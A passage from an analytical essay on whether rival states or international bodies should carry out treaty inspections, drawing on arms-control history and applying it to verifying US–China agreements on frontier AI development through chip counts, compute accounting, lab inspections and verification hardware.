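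Most of these complaints were about findings on events outside Russia, and those findings often rested on evidence that Russia could not check for itself. Suspected bias did not lead the United States or Russia to shut secretariat inspectors out of its own weapon sites in any of the cases. This may be because measuring the nerve agent in a tank leaves an inspector little room for prejudice, while deciding who dropped a gas cylinder on a house requires judgment.

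Bias can also work in the host's favour, as Soviet negotiators complained in 1959. Coe and Vaynman worry that a biased inspectorate might find evidence of cheating and withhold it.

A government that fears an unfair verdict has a further reason to prefer rival inspectors, because a rival can keep its suspicions private. Discretion may even help a treaty survive. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* argues that publicising violations can weaken international rules by making cheating look more common and more threatening, and that governments that understand this publicise violations selectively. A secretariat that reports to dozens of governments has less control over what becomes public. But rivals don't always keep their suspicions private. In 2023, the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating New START.

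Bias explains a good deal about who gets to judge compliance, which the Soviet Union fought over in 1961 and Russia in 2018, but much less about which inspectors states admit to their sites.

### Reciprocity

Equal rights helped sustain the missile inspections, whereas the IAEA's visits give the United States nothing similar in return. The OPCW falls between the two, because the United States could not send its own officers to Russia's chemical depots but could count on the OPCW's inspectors to visit them.

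The uranium purchase is the main evidence against reciprocity as the explanation, since Russia accepted unequal visits in return for money. The host needs some benefit, but it does not have to be the right to inspect the other side.

Equal rights are not always enough to get a state to accept inspections either. Coe and Vaynman write that Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces between the world wars, although the other powers would have had to accept them too. The British navy department warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low and that Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this. Ministers especially worried about France finding out, a friendly country that relied on a British promise of help against Germany. It would have made little difference who employed the inspectors, because almost any inspection report would have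 revealed the shortage.

### How sensitive the site is

Coe and Vaynman explain such refusals with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. An agreement requires monitoring good enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats. But the monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would gain more by using what it learns in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement.

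Suppose the second state needs inspections with at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. If the first state can safely tolerate inspections with a 70 percent chance, a deal is possible. If it can tolerate only 40 percent, no deal is possible, even though both states would save money by not arming.

The physical nature of the weapon affects the first number, because inspectors have to look harder for something small that a state can build quickly or pass off as a civilian product. The second number depends on what other secrets the site contains. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on making them into bombs. Production happens in a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Bomb-making could be done at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to search places full of unrelated secrets.

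In the model, the two sides would always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying. The inspected state could then open up as far as necessary at no risk to itself. Coe and Vaynman find in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm, so mutual inspection does not by itself remove the problem.

The INF negotiations provide the best test, because the two countries and the type of inspector stayed the same while the procedures changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections at missile facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then imagined Soviet inspectors in their own weapons factories and decided they could not accept their own proposal. Chayes adds that by 1986 Gorbachev was willing to go further towards challenge inspections than the United States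 was.

The negotiators then narrowed the inspectors' access. The United States proposed that inspectors monitor a single missile factory, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments decided this was acceptable. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

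Iraq and South Africa are at opposite extremes. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to the office that protected him. South Africa had much less left to protect after voluntarily dismantling its nuclear weapons, and, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, it gave the IAEA extensive access at any time and place.

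The theory is hard to disprove, because whenever a state refuses inspections, one can say its secrets must have been too valuable. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this problem by looking at what officials wrote at the time. That works better for Britain and the United States than for the Soviet Union, whose records of internal discussions are harder to obtain. Their model also has only two states and no secretariat, which they discuss briefly in their conclusion. The model is better at explaining how much access states will give than whom they will give it to.

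It also explains little about timing. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A state that expects deception from its adversary may take a calculated risk when the adversary's politics become uncertain, but it will insist on intensive verification. This argument fits the INF Treaty, which followed Gorbachev's rise to power, but does not explain why the inspectors came from the two governments.

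### The number of parties

The simplest explanation for who inspects is how many states have joined the treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that two countries can inspect each other, but hundreds would struggle to coordinate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which makes 18,528 pairs of states. The paper adds that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

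They drew on a database at Uppsala University of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same database and broke down its 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out:

- In agreements between two parties, rivals inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95 percent.
- In agreements with more parties, rivals inspect each other under 53 percent of the mechanisms. A body created by the treaty carries out 26 percent, and an existing outside body 21 percent.
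- Institutions hold 9 of the 13 rights to carry out challenge inspections, although they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

The figures should be read with some caution. Both teams did this work during a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and their pages disagree about the number of agreements, giving 31 and 33. The 99 mechanisms are also not 99 independent decisions. *U.S.-Russian Bilateral Arms Control Regime* (Miasnikov 2003) counts five types of inspection in the INF Treaty and fourteen in START. If the database lists each type separately, those two treaties could account for almost a third of the bilateral total. The database also records what treaties say, which may differ from what each government would have preferred.

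Even so, the count fits poorly with the idea that states restrict international inspectors more than rival ones. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while rivals tend to examine particular items more closely. They take the challenge rights as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states suspect each other. The negotiators may have had this in mind, but no OPCW member is known to have used its right to request a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect.

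The number of parties doesn't explain the difference either, since rivals do the inspecting in about half of the multilateral mechanisms. The Stockholm Document had 35 participants and START had five after the Soviet collapse, yet both used national inspectors. Two states can also set up a joint agency, as Argentina and Brazil did in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

But the number of parties does help explain why the OPCW inspected the American and Russian chemical stockpiles. Once the Convention had created a secretariat to inspect everyone, the rival inspections agreed in 1990 became optional. The number of parties to a treaty therefore seems to influence who inspects, though how much the inspectors see depends partly on how sensitive the site is.

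### States left outside

At the Vienna workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from non-nuclear states objected that when two nuclear powers inspect only each other, everyone else has to take their compliance "on trust". They have a strong case, since their states gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise to work towards disarmament.

Defenders of bilateral inspection could reply that outsiders can rely on the rivalry itself, and this is a good answer when only one side cheats. American and Russian officials each had strong reason to expose the other's cheating. But the argument fails when both sides want to hide the same thing. Two powers that had each kept a few hundred warheads in reserve, for example, might be happy to certify each other's compliance. It also fails when each side ignores the other's small violations to keep a useful treaty alive.

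An international agency would answer part of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. In *Decentralized Approaches to Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Philippe expects that every state in a disarmament treaty with many members may want a direct role in judging compliance. He also warns that a central agency relies on a few countries for technology and money, so losing one of them could cripple it. He proposed to study monitoring systems that use cryptography to let many states check the same data without trusting a central body. His paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

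The objection is hard to satisfy because the countries that make it are also the ones from which hosts most need to keep warhead designs secret. In the example above, the host would lose 40 for each of these countries that learned the designs. From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one. The Vienna workshop considered whether outsiders needed the full records of each warhead, or whether a scrambled version would be enough to show that nobody had altered them.

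### China's record

The United States and the Soviet Union shaped most of these cases, so China is a useful check on the explanations. China has accepted both international and rival inspectors, but it has never let a rival inspect its strategic nuclear forces.

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has received hundreds of OPCW inspections, many of them at sites in its very large chemical industry. OPCW inspectors also check the destruction of chemical shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japanese specialists take part in this work on Chinese soil. China has good reason to allow this, because Japan pays to get rid of the dangerous weapons, and the secrets in the shells are Japanese and about eighty years old.

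It has been more careful with the IAEA, which has no right to look for undeclared work there. Chayes writes that China and Russia have echoed American complaints that intrusive inspections endanger trade secrets and national security. Chayes adds that careful analysis does not always support these claims.

In April 1997 China signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders. The parties exchange data on those forces and may send their own officers to check it. China and the Soviet Union had fought on this frontier in 1969, so accepting inspections was a real concession, though relations were much warmer by 1997. The agreement leaves out strategic nuclear forces. The case fits the explanations fairly well, because the inspection rights were mutual and the troops and tanks near the border were not among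 China's most valuable secrets.

China's 2022 audit deal with the United States concerned company accounts, but the argument was similar. An American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. For more than a decade China refused to give it full access to auditors' files in China, saying they might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing.

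In August 2022 American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors choose which audits to examine, see complete files and interview the auditors. That autumn more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms. Chinese regulators described the terms as reciprocal, but they probably signed because of the threat to Chinese companies. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have been moving some of its most sensitive files out of the inspectors' reach before it opened the rest.

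China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, and it gave this as its reason for refusing to join their arms control talks in 2019 and 2020. A smaller force also depends more on concealment, since an enemy that knew where all the missiles were might hope to destroy them in a single attack. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, even a simple count at declared bases could endanger China more than the United States, and if an international inspector's map leaked, it would be as dangerous as an American one. But nobody has offered China a choice between rival and international inspectors for the same weapons, so we can't tell from its record which it would prefer.

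## Who would inspect for an international AI agency

Researchers have proposed both rival and international inspectors for frontier AI. In August 2026, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, suggested placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues called in April 2026 for a new treaty organisation with its own staff. No treaty yet sets rules for such inspectors to verify. Like the test-ban plans of 1958, these proposals show what researchers think would work, and governments might accept much less.

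### What inspectors would check

An AI agreement might limit the computing power used to train a model, require safety tests before release, or ban certain research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would confirm that the large computing jobs a developer declares matched its description and followed the rules. They would also look for undeclared large jobs, in known or hidden data centres. The paper uses "large" to mean thousands of specialised AI chips running for months.

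The checks differ greatly in how much they reveal. The most valuable secret is usually a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model.

| Check | What inspectors need | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Access to the machines, sales records | Where a country's data centres are and how powerful they are |
| Training runs | Computer logs, power readings, sometimes code | Algorithms and training data |
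| Tests of a finished model | Controlled access to the model | Weights, and weaknesses an attacker could use |
| Use of a released model | Records of what the chips are running | Customers' data |
| Research | Logs, code and staff messages | Nearly everything the company knows |

Counting chips is the closest of these to counting missiles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, so they could start immediately. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about a model from seeing the chips, but a map of the data centres would help anyone planning to attack them.

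A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing, so Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting". Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 7 million, only 200,000 are left, too few for a secret training run that needs a million. But ten such data centres would have two million spare chip-hours, and a developer might link the sites to train one model. Inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small sites too.

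Someone also has to confirm that the permitted jobs used 7 million chip-hours. That usually requires examining the code or running part of the job again, which could reveal the developer's methods.

### What a leak would cost

In the earlier numerical example, a host lost 10 if its rival learned a secret and 4 for each of five other states that learned it. Those numbers suited missiles, but the training methods of a leading American company would be worth much more to China, which has the engineers and data centres to use them at once.

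Suppose the host now loses 50 if its rival learns the secret, and nothing else changes. Under rival inspection, the host's net loss is 50 − 8 = 42, because it still gains 8 from inspecting the rival. Under a secretariat, its expected loss is (50 + 20)*p* = 70*p*, where *p* is the chance of a leak to all six states. At *p* = 10 percent the expected loss is 7, and the secretariat is worse only if *p* exceeds 60 percent.

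| Secret | Cost of rival inspectors | Cost of a secretariat at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles at a base | 2 | 3 |
| Warhead design | 2 | 21 |
| AI training methods | 42 | 7 |

The ranking for warheads reverses, because in AI the rival gains the most from the secret.

Ten percent may understate the risk, since more valuable secrets attract more determined spies. But the result holds up fairly well. If the rival had a 50 percent chance of getting into the secretariat's files and the other five states each had a 5 percent chance, the expected loss from using the secretariat would be 25 + 1 = 26, still well below 42.

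The result is less certain if the secret is the weights of a model that can break into computer networks, because those weights would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. If the host lost 40 for each of the five other states, its expected loss with the secretariat would be 250*p*, and the secretariat would become the worse choice once *p* exceeded about 17 percent.

### American and Chinese inspectors inside the laboratories

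*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes rival inspectors anyway. Under its "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese auditors could walk around each other's AI companies and data centres and question the staff. They could also read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

Choussat and Khoja say most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so inspectors could use the existing monitoring systems. To enforce a ban on AI systems that develop their successors on their own, for example, inspectors would look first at the largest computing jobs and ask what each was for. To find hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use.

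This plan could catch violations that a chip count would miss, and it requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But the plan would also let a rival see nearly everything.

Choussat and Khoja reply that AI secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs often and post breakthroughs on the company chat. A foreign government can also bribe or threaten staff, hack the network or tamper with hardware before delivery. If China will get the secrets anyway, admitting Chinese inspectors does little further harm.

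In the example, if the rival has a 90 percent chance of stealing the secret without inspections, letting its inspectors in adds only 10 percent of 50, or 5, to the host's expected loss. The host gains 8 in return, for a net gain of 3. With a secretariat that has a 10 percent risk of a leak, the host would lose 2.5, mostly because of the other five states. Rival inspectors are then the better choice, but only if the chance of theft is above about 78 percent. If the secretariat inspects the rival too, and the host values that at 6, the chance has to be above 91 percent, so the reply succeeds only if theft is nearly certain.

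No independent test of the claim is publicly known, and the available evidence is mixed. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This shows that China's developers want what American companies have, but it also suggests that they don't have all of it, since someone with a copy of the weights has little need to distil the model. American officials still say the United States is ahead of China, which would be surprising if every secret leaked quickly, although China's shortage of advanced chips could also explain the lead.

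Theft also gives a rival less than whole-lab inspection would. A thief may get one model, or part of the code, with no one to explain it. Inspectors would see new work every day and could question the engineers. They would have to be good engineers to tell a banned experiment from a permitted one, and a good engineer can often repeat an experiment after reading about it.

Inspectors could also learn how to sabotage a laboratory. Choussat and Khoja compare an inspector's view of the laboratory to that of its head of security, who knows where the defences are weak. They suggest that a country denied inspections could poison its rival's training data or attack the rival's chips. A government that took this threat seriously would hesitate to show a rival its defences.

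Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases. But the warheads could be covered, and escorts controlled what inspectors saw. Inspecting a whole AI lab is closer to handing over the design files. Choussat and Khoja don't say whether a host could refuse an inspector. If START's narrow grounds for refusal applied, the United States would have to admit a Chinese intelligence officer it had never caught spying.

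### A treaty organisation with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, with a monitoring network as its main tool. The network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, along with any readings companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a state asked or the data looked unusual.

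The emphasis on remote monitoring has some precedent. In one database of arms agreements, international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. For instance, the organisation preparing to enforce the 1996 nuclear test ban has a monitoring network of 337 facilities.

The most unusual feature is that certain anomalies in the use of computing power would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to accuse another, a requirement that has left the OPCW's challenge inspections unused. The Western plan of 1958 also included automatic inspections, and the Soviet Union demanded a veto over them.

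Automatic triggers also go off by mistake. Suppose the network monitors 500 data centres, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every month. Inspectors would make about 60 needless visits a year, three times the maximum that the Americans proposed for the Soviet Union in 1961. Governments would probably demand a less sensitive trigger or a yearly limit on visits, and either would help a careful cheat.

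The organisation's own staff would see the data, and member states would share information. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the rules on access for later work. If the organisation copied the OPCW's rules, a state could refuse any proposed inspector without giving a reason.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers how 24 of the IAEA's tools might each apply to AI. In one adaptation, companies would send a central body a confidential list of the chips, servers and networking equipment in each data centre. Krawec thinks confidentiality might make companies more willing to take part, but rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

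### Letting devices do the looking

Three technical reports try to reduce what any inspector sees. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three use equipment:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what the chips do.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared job.
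- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, to estimate how much computing took place.

The other three depend on people. Employees could report violations confidentially, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could keep spying. Governments could begin these soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the equipment until engineers do much more work on it.

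In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on equipment because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might also cover. One scheme combines special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

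Scher and Thiergart describe how a shared data centre could check a developer's declared training run by repeating parts of it to see whether the results matched. If 5 percent of the declared run were false, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a false one, assuming that a repeat always exposes a false part. Baker and colleagues do not take that for granted, and list detecting code designed to fool such a test as an unsolved problem.

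Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that reveals less, which is to group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. Inspectors would need to check the wiring but not the code.

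| Design | Who inspects | Who sees raw data | What the host could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choussat and Khoja | American and Chinese auditors | The rival's auditors | Not specified |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Staff of a new treaty organisation | The organisation | Left for later work |
| Baker and colleagues | Devices, backed by interviews and informants | Ideally only the devices | A device it had not vetted |
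| Harack and colleagues | Devices and a jointly verified data centre | Ideally only the machines | Hardware it had not verified |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors for chip counts, shared computers for code | Inspectors see chips, and the shared computers see code | Code it had not approved, in tests of models |

In the three technical designs, the host's most important veto is over equipment. This would be a sensible change from screening inspectors by nationality, but a government could delay inspections for years by refusing every device, much as it could by refusing every inspector.

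Where the equipment comes from could also be a serious problem. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for checks built into chips. China would have reason to worry about American chips in a shared data centre after UNSCOM's experience with American relay stations. The United States limits which chips China may have, so it might also object to the data centre.

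### Pairing the rivals under one agency

Argentina and Brazil combine rival inspectors with a joint agency. Each had built a uranium enrichment plant in secret, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's plants. In 1991 the two governments set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro.

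ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most of the inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear establishment and work for the agency only during missions. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that oversees ABACC, so neither can be outvoted. The IAEA also inspects the plants, under an agreement in force since 1994, and reaches its own conclusions, so other countries don't have to rely on Brazil and Argentina's word.

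Governments lend these inspectors, as they lent most of UNSCOM's, but this is less troubling because each host knows which government lent them and has its own inspectors on the other side.

ABACC did not remove the need for secrecy. In 2004 Brazil refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. The IAEA eventually accepted a compromise that kept the machines themselves hidden.

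Chinese staff could inspect American sites for a joint AI agency and American staff Chinese ones, with a secretariat from other countries checking their work. This might produce fairer findings than either government would alone. It would do much less to protect the host's secrets, because the inspectors would still go home with what they had learned. In the cost example, the host would still lose close to 42 if inspectors could read the research logs. This arrangement is better suited to counting chips and checking wiring than to reading those logs.

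Argentina and Brazil also had an easier problem than the United States and China, which are still competing for the lead in AI. By 1991 Argentina and Brazil had elected civilian governments and good relations, and neither had nuclear weapons to protect.

### Pass-or-fail tools and summaries for other states

A secretariat could instead send its own staff with tools that report only a pass or a fail, like the information barrier for plutonium. Such tools would be easier to test for AI, because the inspectorate could use a published model whose weights anyone can download, whereas the IAEA had no realistic sample on which to test its device. Associated Press notes that Chinese developers favour open models, so the inspectorate would have many to choose from.

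However, a pass-or-fail tool needs a clear question, such as whether a training run used more computing power than the limit. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also expect AI to change so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. If approving an AI tool took as long as the 18-month reviews expected for the plutonium device, the tool could be out of date before inspectors used it.

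The United States and China could also inspect each other and give everyone else a summary. This would be quick to set up and would keep their secrets from third countries. But, as with warheads, both powers might want to hide the same thing, in this case how capable their models had become. The summary would be more believable if a secretariat had watched some inspections or kept sealed copies of the records.

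The United States and China couldn't carry out all the inspections by themselves, because companies can rent chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The new American restrictions of November 2026 may reduce those shares. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese territory would miss the rented machines, so the countries that host those machines would have to agree to inspections too.

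### Finding the inspectors

An international agency would struggle to hire people who understand frontier AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Many skilled people would accept lower pay for work they believed in, but perhaps not for long. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years of service.

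Governments have the same trouble at home. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The American budget would pay for 30 senior engineers at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computers. Lee and Hedlin add that China has no equivalent central body.

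Money is probably the easier part of the problem. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with the billions of dollars it can cost to train a model. Member governments would have to accept that the agency's inspectors earn several times as much as its director, or make the companies pay for the inspectors.

Most qualified applicants would have worked for the companies they would inspect, and might still own shares in them or hope to return. The agency could keep inspectors away from their former employers, but the few leading companies all compete with one another, so each would worry about inspectors who had worked for a rival. Barring inspectors from joining an AI company for a year or two after they leave the agency would help, because AI methods go out of date quickly.

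A background in the industry can also cause political trouble. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the American testing centre after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. A government that won't accept a former Anthropic researcher in its own testing centre may well object to one at an international agency.

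The agency would also have few nationalities to choose from. Lee and Hedlin cite a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. Britain's relatively well-funded institute could supply some inspectors, but China might regard them much as Russia regarded Britons at Zaporizhzhia. An agency that hired widely would have to train many of its staff, and for its first few years it would probably depend on Americans and Chinese for the hardest work.

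Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use AI agents to search company records for violations, which would reduce the number of people needed. If the agents were the company's own, inspectors would be relying on the company's software to report its violations, so they would need to bring their own agents or have some way of testing the company's.

Domestic auditing may eventually produce more candidates. Six American companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent evaluators an ongoing role inside laboratories, a Chinese technology analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.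 People who worked as auditors would at least have experience inspecting a laboratory without being its employees.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but as of early December 2026 neither is publicly known to have said whether it would admit foreign inspectors to its AI companies.

They had held one round of official AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, and that China announced a new dialogue after the two countries' presidents met in Beijing in May 2026.

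In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American limits on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A few days later, the two governments announced the alert channel and a further round of talks for November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

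Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The two governments can share advice on testing without letting each other check the results.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government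 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector would have to know how an army makes decisions in wartime.

The clearest American statement on verification came in September, before these meetings, from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI. He said China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could not check any promise China made. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News. The technical reports dispute the claim that verification is impossible, at least for chip counts. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes a treaty organisation look unlikely while he is in office.

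Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other specialists, discusses verification by oversight, by technical proof and through computing infrastructure. It says the methods vary in maturity and calls for more research, testing and contact with officials before anyone settles on an arrangement both countries could accept.

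Asia Society doubts that either government is ready to negotiate the details. In both countries, the agencies with authority lack the expertise to test frontier models, which is mostly held by people without authority. An inspection agreement would need both expertise and authority, since somebody has to decide which logs a visiting inspector may read.

American and Chinese officials have held informal talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites, including national laboratories, which is a small sign that China might consider rival inspectors in the nuclear field. A source told CNN that the Chinese had raised the idea first, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The talks were still preliminary in October, and such visits would build confidence without verifying a treaty. China still refused to discuss limits on its nuclear forces.

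Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.
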